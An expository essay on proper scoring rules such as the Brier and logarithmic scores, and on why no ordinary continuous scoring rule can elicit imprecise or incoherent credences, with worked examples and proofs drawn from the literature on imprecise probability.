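# Eliciting Imprecise or Incoherent Credences and the Limits of Proper Scoring

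## How does a scoring rule get an honest probability out of a forecaster?

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually given as a number from 0 to 1. A weather forecaster who thinks rain a little more likely than not might have a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow. Nobody can observe that number directly, and the forecaster may have reasons to announce a different one, such as wanting to look decisive or fearing blame for a missed storm. Elicitation is the process of getting the forecaster to report their actual credence. The standard tool is a scoring rule, a function that assigns a penalty to a reported probability once the outcome is known. Meteorologists use scoring rules to grade forecasts, economists use them to elicit beliefs in experiments, and statisticians use them to fit models to data.

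If the scoring function is well chosen, a forecaster who wants the lowest expected penalty can do no better than report their true probability. The short proof assumes that the forecaster has exactly one probability for each event and that these probabilities are consistent with one another. Much of the philosophy and statistics of elicitation deals with cases where these assumptions fail. The evidence may support only a range of probabilities, a person's credences may contradict one another, or the forecaster may be a neural network with no settled degree of belief.

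Credences are coherent if they obey the probability axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) states, and incoherent otherwise. A contradiction gets credence 0, a certainty gets 1, and everything else lies between. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences, so the credences in A and not-A must add up to 1.

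### The Brier score

The best-known scoring rule came out of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that knowing how they would be graded tempted forecasters there into "hedging" or "playing the system". He remarked that it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to predict the weather. He wanted a scoring rule that gave forecasters no reason to report anything except what they believed.

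His answer was to square the error. Let x be the reported probability and code the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared difference between the two: (1 − x)² if the event happens, x² if it does not. Lower is better. (Brier's own formula adds up the squared errors for every class of outcome, so for rain and no rain it comes out twice as large and runs from 0 to 2.)

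Now suppose the forecaster's credence is p. By her own lights the expected penalty for reporting x is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x².

Multiply this out and most of it cancels, leaving p − 2px + x², which is the same as

(x − p)² + p(1 − p).

Under the quadratic score, a forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports x expects a penalty of (x − p)² + p(1 − p). Her report affects only the first term, which is zero when x = p and positive otherwise. Reporting p is therefore the only way to minimize her expected penalty, and any other report raises it by (x − p)². If she believes 0.7 and reports 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.21. If she reports 0.9 instead, she expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is 0.04 worse.

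Squaring matters because a penalty equal to the plain distance between report and outcome, 1 − x or x, would encourage exaggeration. The expected penalty would then be p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x, which is a straight line in x, so its lowest point is at one end. Our forecaster at 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for an honest report and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. Anyone graded this way who understood the rule would report only 0 or 1.

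The leftover term, p(1 − p), is the penalty an honest forecaster expects. It shrinks as her credence moves towards 0 or 1, from 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 to 0.09 at 0.9 or 0.1, so she has a reason to learn more before she reports. This is part of what Gneiting and Raftery (2005) mean in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* when they write that such rules encourage careful assessments as well as honest ones. Brier gave an example with ten real forecasts, in which it rained on three of the ten occasions. Someone with no skill who said 0.3 every time would have averaged a penalty of 0.21 (on the halved scale), while the actual forecasts averaged 0.095.

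### Proper and strictly proper

Other functions share the property. For a single event, any scoring rule is a pair of penalties for a report x, g₁(x) if the event happens and g₀(x) if it does not. In *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane call the rule proper if, for every p from 0 to 1, the report x = p minimises the expected penalty p·g₁(x) + (1 − p)·g₀(x). It is strictly proper if x = p is the only report that does so.

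A rule that is proper but not strictly proper may fail to elicit a forecaster's exact probability. Suppose a rule treats any report above 0.5 as a "yes" and any other report as a "no", and gives a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This rule is proper, since a forecaster whose probability is 0.7 cannot lower her expected penalty by reporting anything other than 0.7. But her expected penalty is the same if she reports 0.51 or 0.99, so her report shows only which side of 0.5 her probability is on.

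The second standard example of a strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, −log of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. The expected penalty is −p log x − (1 − p) log(1 − x), and setting its slope to zero gives x = p again. If a forecaster's probability is 0.7, reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 raises her expected Brier penalty by the same 0.04. Under the logarithmic score (with natural logarithms), reporting 0.9 raises it by about 0.15 and reporting 0.5 by about 0.08, and a report of 1 for something that then fails to happen brings an infinite penalty. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open grades its users with the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. They credit the first clear statement of propriety to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy.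 Gneiting and Raftery's paper treats scores as rewards, so that higher is better, while most recent work treats them as penalties.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, restate a theorem that shows what all strictly proper rules have in common. It is easiest to explain with tickets that each pay 1 if the event happens. A forecaster with credence p should want a ticket priced below p and refuse one priced above p. A proper scoring rule is equivalent, up to a constant, to offering her a set of these tickets at different prices and treating a report of x as an order for every ticket priced below x. If she reports x when her credence is p, she makes the wrong choice on every ticket priced between x and p, and each mistake costs her, in expectation, the gap between p and the ticket's price. If the tickets are spread evenly over the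 prices from 0 to 1, at the right density, these losses add up to exactly (x − p)², and the rule is the Brier score. If they are all priced at 0.5, the result is the yes-or-no rule above.

The rule is strictly proper if and only if there are tickets in every interval of prices, however narrow, because then every misreport leads to the wrong decision on some of them. Under any strictly proper rule, the expected penalty therefore grows as the report moves further from p in either direction.

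### Why not ask for a betting price?

A scoring rule amounts to a set of implicit bets, but the older method of eliciting credences used explicit ones. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the school that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief, at first proposed to measure a person's credence by the price at which she would trade a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. She acts as the bookie and names a price. An opponent, the gambler, then decides whether to buy the ticket from her or sell it to her at that price. Her uncertainty about which he would choose was meant to give her a reason to name the price she considers fair.

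The same set-up gives the traditional argument for coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that a bookie whose prices break the probability axioms exposes herself to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees her a net loss.

The forecaster may not post her honest price if she knows something about the gambler. Say her own fair price is 0.50, and she has good reason to think the gambler values the ticket at 0.75. If she posts 0.50, he buys and she expects no profit. If she posts 0.70, he still buys and she expects to make 0.20 on every ticket, so she posts 0.70. An observer who took that price for her credence would be wrong by 0.20 and couldn't detect the error from her behaviour, since 0.70 for the event and 0.30 against it are coherent prices.

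Schervish and colleagues consider the extreme case of a gambler who already knows how the event turned out. Whatever price x the forecaster posts between 0 and 1, he takes the winning side. If the event happened, she sells him a ticket worth 1 for x and loses 1 − x. If it did not, she buys a worthless ticket for x and loses x. Her expected loss per ticket is p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x, where p is her credence. This is the straight-line penalty from before, so she should again post 1 if her credence is above one half and 0 if it is below. We can then learn little more from her price than which side of one half her credence is on.

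De Finetti came to see this as a defect of the method. Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* reports his reason, which was that either party might exploit differences in "information, competence or shrewdness", turning a measurement into a game. In his later work he preferred to have the person announce forecasts and be penalized by a Brier-type rule, which he said he had invented. The two methods agree about which sets of credences are coherent. But the scoring rule involves no opponent and its terms are fixed, so no opinion about an opponent can make 0.70 a better report than 0.50.

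A forecaster can still sometimes do better by misreporting her credence, even under a proper scoring rule. Schervish and colleagues mention a forecaster who pays her Brier score in one of two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the event. Suppose her credence is 0.5 and the currency she pays in will be worth twice as much if the event happens. Any given penalty is then twice as large in that case, so her best report is two thirds.

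### What the result takes for granted

The derivation assumes that the forecaster has a single probability p for the event and that her credences are coherent, which justifies the weight 1 − p on the second term. It also assumes that she picks the report with the lowest expected penalty, measured by how bad the penalty is for her, and that someone will eventually find out whether the event happened.

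The third is a matter of incentives, and it often fails in practice. The currency example shows one way this can happen. The forecaster may also have an outside interest in the forecast. If she also collects a bonus of 0.2 times whatever probability she reports, her best report is her credence plus 0.1. Her attitude to money matters too. Berkovitz points out that de Finetti's argument requires the value of money to her to be proportional to the amount, and that de Finetti scaled the penalties by constants, fixed in advance, to keep it proportional. People who design forecasting contests have to worry about all these problems, but they arise from the payments, and better payments can at least reduce them.

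As for the fourth, if nobody will ever know the outcome, no penalty can be applied, so a scoring rule gives the forecaster no incentive to be honest. On Berkovitz's reading, de Finetti concluded from this that probabilities apply only to events that someone could verify, though he was relaxed about what counts as verifying. The incentive problem remains even if one rejects that drastic conclusion.

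The first two assumptions concern the belief itself, and no adjustment of the payments will make them true.

### An urn, and a pair of credences that do not add up

An urn holds ten balls. Three are red, and the forecaster knows nothing about the colors of the other seven. What is her credence that the next ball drawn will be red?

It seems clear that her probability should not be below 0.3, but her evidence fits any value from 0.3 to 1. Many philosophers would say that she then has an imprecise credence, represented by a set of probabilities, called her credal set, instead of a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her state of mind to a whole committee in which each member holds one precise opinion. For a single event, the lowest value in the set is the lower probability and the highest is the upper probability, here 0.3 and 1. If she had known nothing about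 any of the ten balls, the set would run from 0 to 1 and would be called vacuous.

Ordinary choices give some support to this way of describing people. In a well-known problem due to Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference makes sense for someone maximising expected winnings only if red is more probable than blue, and the second only if blue is more probable than red. So no single probability function fits both. (How common the pattern is remains in dispute, as some experiments have found it less often than the textbooks suggest.)

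A forecaster with a hidden credence of 0.62 still has a best report under the Brier score, even if she has trouble identifying that credence. The harder case is a forecaster with no precise credence, because she has no single probability with which to calculate her expected penalty. Suppose she is choosing between reports of 0.3 and 0.65. For the committee member at 0.3, the expected penalties are 0.21 and about 0.33, so the lower report is better. For the member at 1, they are 0.49 and about 0.12, so the higher report is better. Which one she should give depends on how one ought to choose with a set of probabilities, and there are several rival rules for that. Whichever number she reports, it will look the same as the report of someone who has counted the balls in a much larger urn and found exactly that share of red ones.

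Betting can at least register a range, since the bookie could post one price at which she will buy and a higher one at which she will sell. But she again has a strategic reason to post prices that don't reflect her beliefs. Schervish and colleagues observe that if the gambler knows the outcome, the bookie's safe course is to buy only at 0 and sell only at 1. Whatever she actually thinks, she then posts the same prices as someone with vacuous beliefs.

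The second failure, incoherence, can arise with ordinary questions. A forecaster might say in the morning that she is 0.6 confident a bill will pass, and in the afternoon that she is 0.7 confident it will not. Each answer is precise and may sincerely report how she sees things at the time, but together they add up to 1.3 instead of 1. If she would pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if the bill passes and 0.70 for a ticket that pays 1 if it does not, she spends 1.30 on the pair and gets back exactly 1, so the seller gains 0.30 without risk.

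Suppose a forecaster assigns 0.6 to a bill's passing and 0.7 to its failing. Her expected Brier penalty for reporting 0.6 for its passing depends on the weight we give to failure. If we use 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, the expected penalty is 0.24 and 0.6 is her best report, but this ignores the 0.7 she assigned to failure. If we use 0.7, the result is about 0.35 and the weights no longer sum to 1. In that case, as Berkovitz notes, she does better by announcing numbers other than her own. De Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set earns a lower total Brier score whatever happens.

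## Why can no ordinary scoring rule elicit an interval of probabilities?

The forecaster who faces the urn of ten balls has no honest single number to report, and no ordinary scoring rule can elicit her range of probabilities instead. Such a rule would set a penalty for the pair of lower and upper probabilities she names. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* that no continuous, real-valued scoring rule is strictly proper for intervals. Later work cites the fuller version they published in 2012.

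A real-valued scoring rule gives each report a single number as its penalty in each outcome. If the rule is also continuous, as the Brier score is, a slight change in the report never makes the penalty jump.

"Strictly proper" is harder to define here because the best report for a forecaster with a credal set depends on her decision rule. In this theorem, Seidenfeld and colleagues don't assume a particular rule, but they place two requirements on it. It must minimize the expected penalty when her interval shrinks to a point, and it must satisfy a weak principle of admissibility. Under this principle, if report A never scores worse than report B, then A is an acceptable choice between the two, and if A scores strictly better in both outcomes, B is unacceptable.

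A scoring rule is strictly proper for intervals if a forecaster's own interval is always her only acceptable report. A rule fails this test if one interval never scores worse than another, because a forecaster who holds the second could acceptably report the first.

### Charging for width

One way to adapt the Brier score to a reported interval [p, q] is to score whichever end turns out more accurate. The penalty is then g₁ = (1 − q)² if the event happens and g₀ = p² if it does not. But the vacuous report [0, 1] gets a penalty of zero either way, so everyone would make it.

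Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore consider adding the width of the interval, q − p, to the penalty. Under this rule, the report [0.25, 0.75] receives a total penalty of 1/16 + 1/2 = 9/16, whether or not the event happens. The report [0.5, 0.5], which claims a precise credence of one half, receives a penalty of 1/4 in both cases. So a forecaster whose credal set runs from 0.25 to 0.75 is certain to receive a smaller penalty if she misreports it as a precise credence of one half.

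Suppose we reduce the penalty for width to a quarter of the width. The report [0.25, 0.75] then receives a total penalty of 1/16 + 1/8 = 3/16, whether or not the event occurs. A precise report of 0.5 receives 1/4, so a forecaster whose credence is exactly 0.5 is certain to do better by reporting the interval. The vacuous report [0, 1] also receives 1/4, so a forecaster who knows nothing should report the narrower interval too.

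The same paper tries scoring the two ends separately. For the lower end p, the penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 + p² if it does not. For the upper end q, it is 1 + (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. Each penalty is a Brier score plus 1 in one of the two outcomes. The extra 1s don't change the best report for someone with a single credence, but they do for a cautious forecaster who judges each report by its worst expected penalty over her credal set. She would report her true lower probability if she faced only the first penalty, and her true upper probability if she faced only the second.

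The sum of the halves doesn't elicit both. The vacuous report receives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 in either outcome, while [0.5, 0.5] receives 0.25 + 1.25 = 1.5. A forecaster with vacuous beliefs is again certain to do better by claiming a credence of exactly one half.

The table gives the penalties for three reports under each of these rules. They are the same whether or not the event happens.

| Rule | [0.5, 0.5] | [0.25, 0.75] | [0, 1] |
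|---|---|---|---|
| Better end, no charge for width | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Better end, plus a quarter of the width | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| Better end, plus the full width | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 1 |
| Both ends scored separately and added | 1.5 | 1.625 | 2 |

In each row, one report has the lowest penalty whatever the forecaster believes. This happens because all four rules treat the event and its negation alike, so an interval centered on 0.5 must get the same penalty whether or not the event occurs. The forecaster knows that penalty in advance, so her beliefs can't affect which of two such intervals has the lower penalty, or whether they tie.

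So no scoring rule that treats an event and its negation alike can be strictly proper for intervals, whether or not the rule is continuous. This argument does not apply to rules that treat the two differently.

### The proof for any continuous rule

Suppose that two different intervals, A and B, have the same g₁. Then compare their g₀. If A's is lower, A weakly dominates B: it ties if the event happens and does better if it does not. A forecaster who holds B could then acceptably report A. If B's is lower, the same holds the other way round. If the two also have the same g₀, they tie in both outcomes, and neither forecaster has any incentive to report her own interval rather than the other's. A strictly proper rule must therefore give every interval a different g₁. (The same reasoning applies to g₀.)

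The rule that adds separate scores for the two ends breaks this condition. The vacuous report has a g₁ of 2, and so does a precise report of about 0.293, because (1 − 0.293)² is about one half and the rule doubles it and adds 1. But if the event does not happen, the precise report's penalty is only about 1.17, compared with 2 for the vacuous report.

We can plot each interval as a point, with its lower end p on the horizontal axis and its upper end q on the vertical. Since p can't exceed q, the points fill the triangle on and above the diagonal of the unit square. Precise credences lie on the diagonal, and the vacuous interval is at the corner where p = 0 and q = 1. If we treat g₁ as the height of a surface over this triangle, continuity means that the surface has no jumps, and strict propriety requires that no two points have the same height.

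No such landscape exists. Let A, B and C be any three intervals in order of height, with A lowest. Some path from A to C goes around B. The height changes continuously along this path, from below B's height to above it, so at some point it equals B's height. The path never touches B, so that point is a different interval with the same g₁ as B.

The argument fails for precise credences, as it should, because they lie on a line. Any path along a line from A to C passes through B, so every point has a different height if the ground rises all the way.

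The proof shows that a rival must exist but not where to find it. The 2011 version starts instead from the precise reports, which must obey the theorem about tickets from the previous section. Under a continuous, strictly proper rule for single credences, g₁ falls steadily, without gaps, as the reported number rises from 0 to 1. Take any interval whose g₁ lies somewhere in that range. Some precise report x has exactly the same g₁. If x also has a g₀ no higher than the interval's, a forecaster who holds the interval can acceptably report x instead. If x has the higher g₀, a forecaster whose credence is precisely x should report the interval. So the rule allows either false precision or false vagueness. (If the interval's g₁ lies outside the range, a similar comparison with the reports 0 and 1 gives the same result.)

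Both faults appear in the rules that penalize width. With the full width penalty, [0.25, 0.75] has a loss of 9/16 whether or not the event happens. A precise report of 0.25 also has a loss of 9/16 if the event happens, but only 1/16 if it does not, so the interval does worse than its own lower end. With a quarter of the width penalty, the interval's loss is 3/16. A precise report of about 0.567 has the same g₁, but its loss is about 0.32 if the event does not happen. A forecaster who holds that precise credence should therefore report the interval. Adjusting the width penalty only changes which forecasters have a reason to misreport.

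This second argument uses continuity only along the diagonal, so adding a fixed penalty to every imprecise report, for example, would not avoid it.

### Infinite penalties and jumps

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, restate the result as a problem for a view about rational belief. The philosopher Jim Joyce holds both that credences are rational or not in virtue of their accuracy, meaning their closeness to the truth, and that evidence like the urn's calls for an imprecise credence. On this reading the penalty measures how inaccurate a belief state is, and nobody needs to report anything. The following six assumptions about a single proposition, they prove, cannot all be true:

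1. Imprecision: belief states are sets of numbers between 0 and 1, including all the closed intervals.
2. Quantifiability: a non-negative real number measures how inaccurate a belief state is.
3. Extensionality: that number depends only on the belief state and on whether the proposition is true.
4. Continuity: similar intervals are similarly inaccurate.
5. Admissibility: if a person's own belief state makes some state c rational for her, and d is at least as accurate as c whatever the truth, then d is rational for her too.
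6. Strict immodesty: by a rational person's own lights, her belief state is the only rational one.

The last assumption takes the place of strict propriety, and the proof proceeds as before. Quantifiability and extensionality give each belief state two penalties, g₁ and g₀. Admissibility and strict immodesty together imply that no two belief states have the same g₁ or the same g₀. Imprecision ensures that the belief states include the triangle, and continuity then requires a continuous one-to-one map from the triangle into the real numbers, which is impossible.

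Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's version of the result doesn't assume, as Seidenfeld and colleagues did, that a forecaster with a precise credence minimizes her expected penalty, so a critic of expected-utility theory can't reject it on that ground. Redefining which intervals count as similar doesn't avoid the result either, because the proof works for any measure of distance under which moving both ends of an interval further from those of another, in the same direction, never brings the two intervals closer.

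Continuity is harder to give up than it looks, even though it might seem to be there for mathematical convenience. The walk around B works inside any patch of the triangle, however small, so a measure that meets the other five assumptions must have jumps in every patch. One could argue for a jump in the score where an interval narrows to a single number, because a precise credence may reflect much better evidence, or at extreme states, such as a credence of 0 in something true. But Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler see no principled reason for inaccuracy to jump in every patch.

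One can give every interval its own number if the mapping is allowed to jump everywhere. For endpoints below 1, one could interleave their decimal digits, so that [0.25, 0.75] becomes 0.2755. But then [0.299, 0.75] becomes 0.27959 and [0.3, 0.75] becomes 0.3705, so moving one endpoint by 0.001 moves the result by about 0.09. A score built on such a mapping would avoid ties, but that alone would not make honest reporting the best policy.

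Allowing infinite penalties does not solve the problem, although the logarithmic score already has one and one might think the vacuous interval deserves another for being completely uninformative. If two belief states are both infinitely inaccurate when the proposition is true, they have the same g₁, so one of them is at least as accurate as the other whether the proposition is true or false. At most one state could therefore have an infinite g₁, and at most one an infinite g₀. Adding infinity to the number line gives it an end point, but it is still a line, so the triangle still cannot be mapped into it continuously without overlaps.

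Asking about more outcomes would not help. With k outcomes there are k penalties, and by the same reasoning as before, any k − 1 of them must be enough to identify the report. A precise probability distribution over k outcomes has k − 1 free numbers, because the last follows from the others, so k − 1 penalties can identify it. But a lower and an upper probability for each of three outcomes make six numbers, and two penalties can identify only two. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler credit Catrin Campbell-Moore with pointing out that the proof extends to several propositions. The extended proof needs a deeper theorem of topology, that no continuous one-to-one map takes an open region of a higher-dimensional space into a lower-dimensional one.

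The same obstacle applies to other ways of representing uncertain belief, including Dempster–Shafer functions, which assign weight to sets of outcomes as well as single outcomes, and ranking functions, which grade how firmly a person disbelieves each proposition.

Giving up strict immodesty removes the contradiction. We could, for instance, give each interval the Brier score of its midpoint. This score is continuous and real-valued, and it need not make anyone regard her own belief state as irrational. But the vacuous interval and a precise credence of 0.5 then get identical scores whatever happens, so the score can't help us find out which of the two a forecaster has. Seidenfeld and colleagues instead give up the single number and apply two scores in order of priority.

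### When a report must be best by every probability in the set

A different requirement leads to an even shorter impossibility proof that uses no topology. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) defines a scoring rule as proper if, under every probability in the forecaster's credal set, an honest report has an expected penalty at least as low as that of any other report. (The paper treats scores as rewards, so the inequalities here are reversed.) The rule is strictly proper if at least one probability in the set also makes the honest report strictly better.

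Their theorem is that no scoring rule is strictly proper in this sense. For a single event the argument goes as follows.

A forecaster with vacuous beliefs has a credal set that includes credences of 1 and 0. At a credence of 1, the event is certain to happen, so the vacuous report is best only if its g₁ is at least as low as every other report's. At a credence of 0, the same condition applies to its g₀. Whether or not the event happens, the vacuous report must therefore score at least as well as every other report, including one that correctly predicted the outcome with complete confidence.

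Next take a forecaster with a precise credence p, somewhere strictly between 0 and 1. Propriety requires that she not prefer the vacuous report to her own. Writing V for the vacuous report, this means

p·g₁(p) + (1 − p)·g₀(p) ≤ p·g₁(V) + (1 − p)·g₀(V).

But g₁(p) is at least as large as g₁(V), g₀(p) is at least as large as g₀(V), and the weights p and 1 − p are both positive, so the inequality can hold only if the two reports receive the same penalty in each outcome. The forecaster with a credence of 0.6 then gains nothing by reporting 0.6 instead of claiming total ignorance, so the rule is not strictly proper.

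The same reasoning applies to every interval of more than one point, since each contains some number strictly between 0 and 1. With that number as the probability, the expected penalty for the holder's own report must be no higher than that for the vacuous report, so again all the penalties are equal.

Singh and colleagues conclude that a proper rule must give the same score to every possible report. That is slightly too strong, because it overlooks probabilities equal to 0. Suppose the forecaster is certain that the event won't happen, so p = 0. The g₁ terms then drop out of the inequality, which shows only that g₀(0) = g₀(V). So her penalty if the event does happen can be as large as we like.

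Consider a rule that gives a penalty of 1 to anyone who reported a precise 0 for an event that happens, and a penalty of 0 otherwise. A forecaster who gives the event some chance gets a penalty of 0 by reporting honestly, and no other report can do better. A forecaster who is certain the event won't happen also expects a penalty of 0 from an honest report. The rule is therefore proper by their definition, even though it doesn't treat all reports alike.

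The last step of the proof is to infer equal scores from equal expected scores by considering forecasters who are certain of one outcome, but such a forecaster's expectations determine her score only in that outcome. A regular scoring rule, as the paper defines it, assigns an infinitely bad score when every probability in the report gave zero to what happened.

For a single event, the only exceptions are the precise reports 0 and 1. There are more for a continuous quantity such as tomorrow's rainfall, because a forecaster may give every exact value probability zero. Her report's score can then differ from the vacuous report's, but only on a set of outcomes that has probability zero under every distribution in her credal set. The main theorem still holds, because the forecaster at 0.6 is enough to prove it.

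This result doesn't assume continuity, but it requires far more of the scoring rule than Seidenfeld and colleagues do. It doesn't directly cover a forecaster who will accept a report with the lowest expected penalty under one probability in her set, or a report whose worst expected penalty is lowest. Singh and colleagues attribute the impossibility to the forecaster's indecision among reports, which she can't resolve from her beliefs alone. They propose that the person who will use the forecast tell her how to weigh the probabilities in her set, with some randomness to prevent gaming.

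## What has to change for a set of probabilities to be elicited?

Different probabilities in a forecaster's credal set often make different reports best. Researchers have proposed three ways to elicit the set despite this. One can score its two ends separately and in a strict order, collect every number she would be willing to report, or use a lottery to choose how to combine her probabilities. Each method works only for a forecaster who follows a particular rule for choosing a report in such cases.

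### Three rules for choosing a report

Suppose a forecaster knows that a coin lands heads with probability 0.25 or 0.75, but has no idea which. Her credal set has two members, and she has to report one number for heads under the Brier score.

A report is E-admissible if it has the best expected score under at least one probability in the set. If the coin's chance is either 0.25 or 0.75, only those two reports are E-admissible, because the best report under each probability is that probability itself.

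A report is maximal if no single rival has a better expected score under every probability in the set. By this standard 0.5 is also acceptable, because any higher report does worse than 0.5 if the coin's chance is 0.25, and any lower report does worse if it is 0.75. A report of 0.8 is not maximal, because 0.75 does better in both cases. Every E-admissible report is maximal, but a maximal report may not be E-admissible, as 0.5 is not here.

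Γ-maximin is the rule of choosing the report whose worst expected result is best. The name refers to maximizing the minimum expected reward, which for penalties means minimizing the maximum expected penalty. A report of 0.25 has an expected penalty of about 0.19 if the coin's chance of landing heads is 0.25, but 0.44 if it is 0.75. A report of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.25 in both cases, and every other report has a higher expected penalty in its worst case. She therefore reports 0.5, although she is certain that the coin's chance is not 0.5.

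For a forecaster with a single probability, all three rules reduce to minimizing the expected penalty, so the definition of a proper score didn't need to mention a decision rule. For a credal set, we can't just require the honest report to have the lowest expected penalty, because that doesn't specify which probability to use for the expectation. Once we fix a decision rule, we can call a score proper if the rule always allows the honest report, and strictly proper if it allows only the honest report. The same score can then be strictly proper for one forecaster and useless for another who has the same beliefs but uses a different decision rule.

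The impossibility proof by Seidenfeld and colleagues did not assume a particular rule, but a working elicitation method has to assume one.

### Two scores in a strict order

Seidenfeld and colleagues start from their separate scores for the lower and upper ends of an interval. If r is the reported lower end and P the probability of the event, the expected penalty under the lower score is

P(1 − r)² + (1 − P)(1 + r²) = 1 − 2Pr + r².

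The expected penalty gets smaller as P gets larger, so for a forecaster who uses Γ-maximin, the worst case is the lowest probability in her set, L. Her worst expected penalty is 1 − 2Lr + r², or (r − L)² + 1 − L², which she minimizes only by reporting r = L. The forecaster with the urn of ten balls has a credal set that runs from 0.3 to 1. Her worst expected penalty is 0.91 if she reports 0.3 and 0.95 if she reports 0.5.

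The lower score adds 1 when the event does not happen, which makes that the worse outcome for the forecaster. A cautious forecaster therefore judges every report by the lowest probability of the event in their set.

The upper score instead has an expected penalty of 2P(1 − s) + s², where s is the reported upper end. This penalty grows with P, so the worst case is the highest probability in the set, and the best report is that probability.

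Neither score would elicit an endpoint of the interval from a forecaster who chooses by E-admissibility. For any fixed P, 1 − 2Pr + r² is lowest at r = P, so every number from 0.3 to 1 is an E-admissible answer to the question about the urn's lower probability.

Bailie and Derr (2025), in *Property Elicitation on Imprecise Probabilities*, give a general account of what worst-case scoring elicits. The forecaster gives the answer that would be right for the distribution in their set with the highest Bayes risk, which is the expected penalty of the best possible report. Under the lower score this risk is 1 − P², which is highest at the bottom of the interval. Under the upper score it is 1 − (1 − P)², which is highest at the top. Under the Brier score it is P(1 − P), so a forecaster with an interval reports the point nearest to 0.5.

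This also explains why adding the two scores fails. The best report under the sum is r = s = P, with an expected penalty of 1 + 2P − 2P². That penalty is highest when P is the point of the interval nearest to 0.5. A Γ-maximin forecaster reports that point as both her lower and upper end, so for the urn she reports [0.5, 0.5].

Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore keep the two scores separate and rank reports lexicographically. The forecaster compares reports by their lower scores and uses the upper scores only to break ties. In the urn example, every report whose lower end is 0.3 ties for the best lower score. Among those, the report whose upper end is 1 has the best upper score. Her only acceptable report is [0.3, 1], while a forecaster with a precise credence of 0.6 reports [0.6, 0.6].

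The topological obstacle disappears because each outcome now yields two penalties instead of one. The triangle of intervals can be mapped continuously and one-to-one into a plane, but not into a line. If the event happens, the lower score is (1 − r)² and the upper score is 1 + (1 − s)², which together determine r and s.

The drawback is that the two penalties can't be traded off at any exchange rate. Paying both in money and making the upper one count for very little, say a hundredth as much as the other, doesn't approximate the strict order. For the urn, the honest report [0.3, 1] then has a worst expected total of 0.920, while [0.3, 0.3] has a worst expected total of about 0.915, so the forecaster claims a precise credence of 0.3. Reducing the weight further doesn't help, as long as it stays above zero. She judges the total against a single worst case, P = 0.3, where the best upper end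 to report is also 0.3. Under the strict order, she judges the upper score against its own worst case, P = 1.

So the method needs a forecaster who applies Γ-maximin to each penalty separately and would not accept even the slightest loss on the first penalty for any gain on the second. Ordinary payments don't produce such preferences. The method fails completely for a forecaster who uses E-admissibility. By each probability in her set, the expected penalty is lowest when she reports that probability as both the lower and upper ends, so she finds only precise reports acceptable.

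### Collecting every forecast that the agent accepts

Schervish and colleagues keep a strictly proper scoring rule for single numbers, such as the Brier score, and ask which numbers a forecaster with a credal set would be willing to report. The table shows these numbers for four credal sets. Its last column uses their second example, a cubic score with a penalty of 1 − 3x² + 2x³ for a report of x if the event happens and 2x³ if it does not.

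| Credal set | E-admissible reports | Maximal reports | Γ-maximin, Brier | Γ-maximin, cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or 0.75 (the coin) | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.577 |
| 0.3 to 1 (the urn) | 0.3 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.577 |
| 0 to 1 (vacuous) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.577 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Under E-admissibility, the permitted reports are exactly the members of the credal set, even if the set has gaps, because under a strictly proper rule each probability in the set has itself as its unique best report. Maximality also permits the numbers in the gaps. The expected penalty grows as a report moves in either direction away from the probability used to calculate that penalty, so no single rival can have a lower expected penalty under two members of the set than a number between them. Both results hold for every strictly proper rule.

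Γ-maximin returns a single number that depends on the score. Under the cubic score, the expected penalty for reporting x when the probability is P is P − 3Px² + 2x³. This is lowest at x = P, so the rule is strictly proper. In terms of tickets, the cubic score has more at high prices than at low ones. The penalty if the event happens equals the penalty if it doesn't at x = √(1/3), or about 0.577, where both are about 0.385. A Γ-maximin forecaster whose set of probabilities spans that point will report it, because her penalty there is the same whether or not the event happens. Her report then shows only that her set spans 0.577, a number fixed by the scoring rule. The middle two rows of the table are identical in the last two columns, although one forecaster has seen three red balls and the other has seen nothing.

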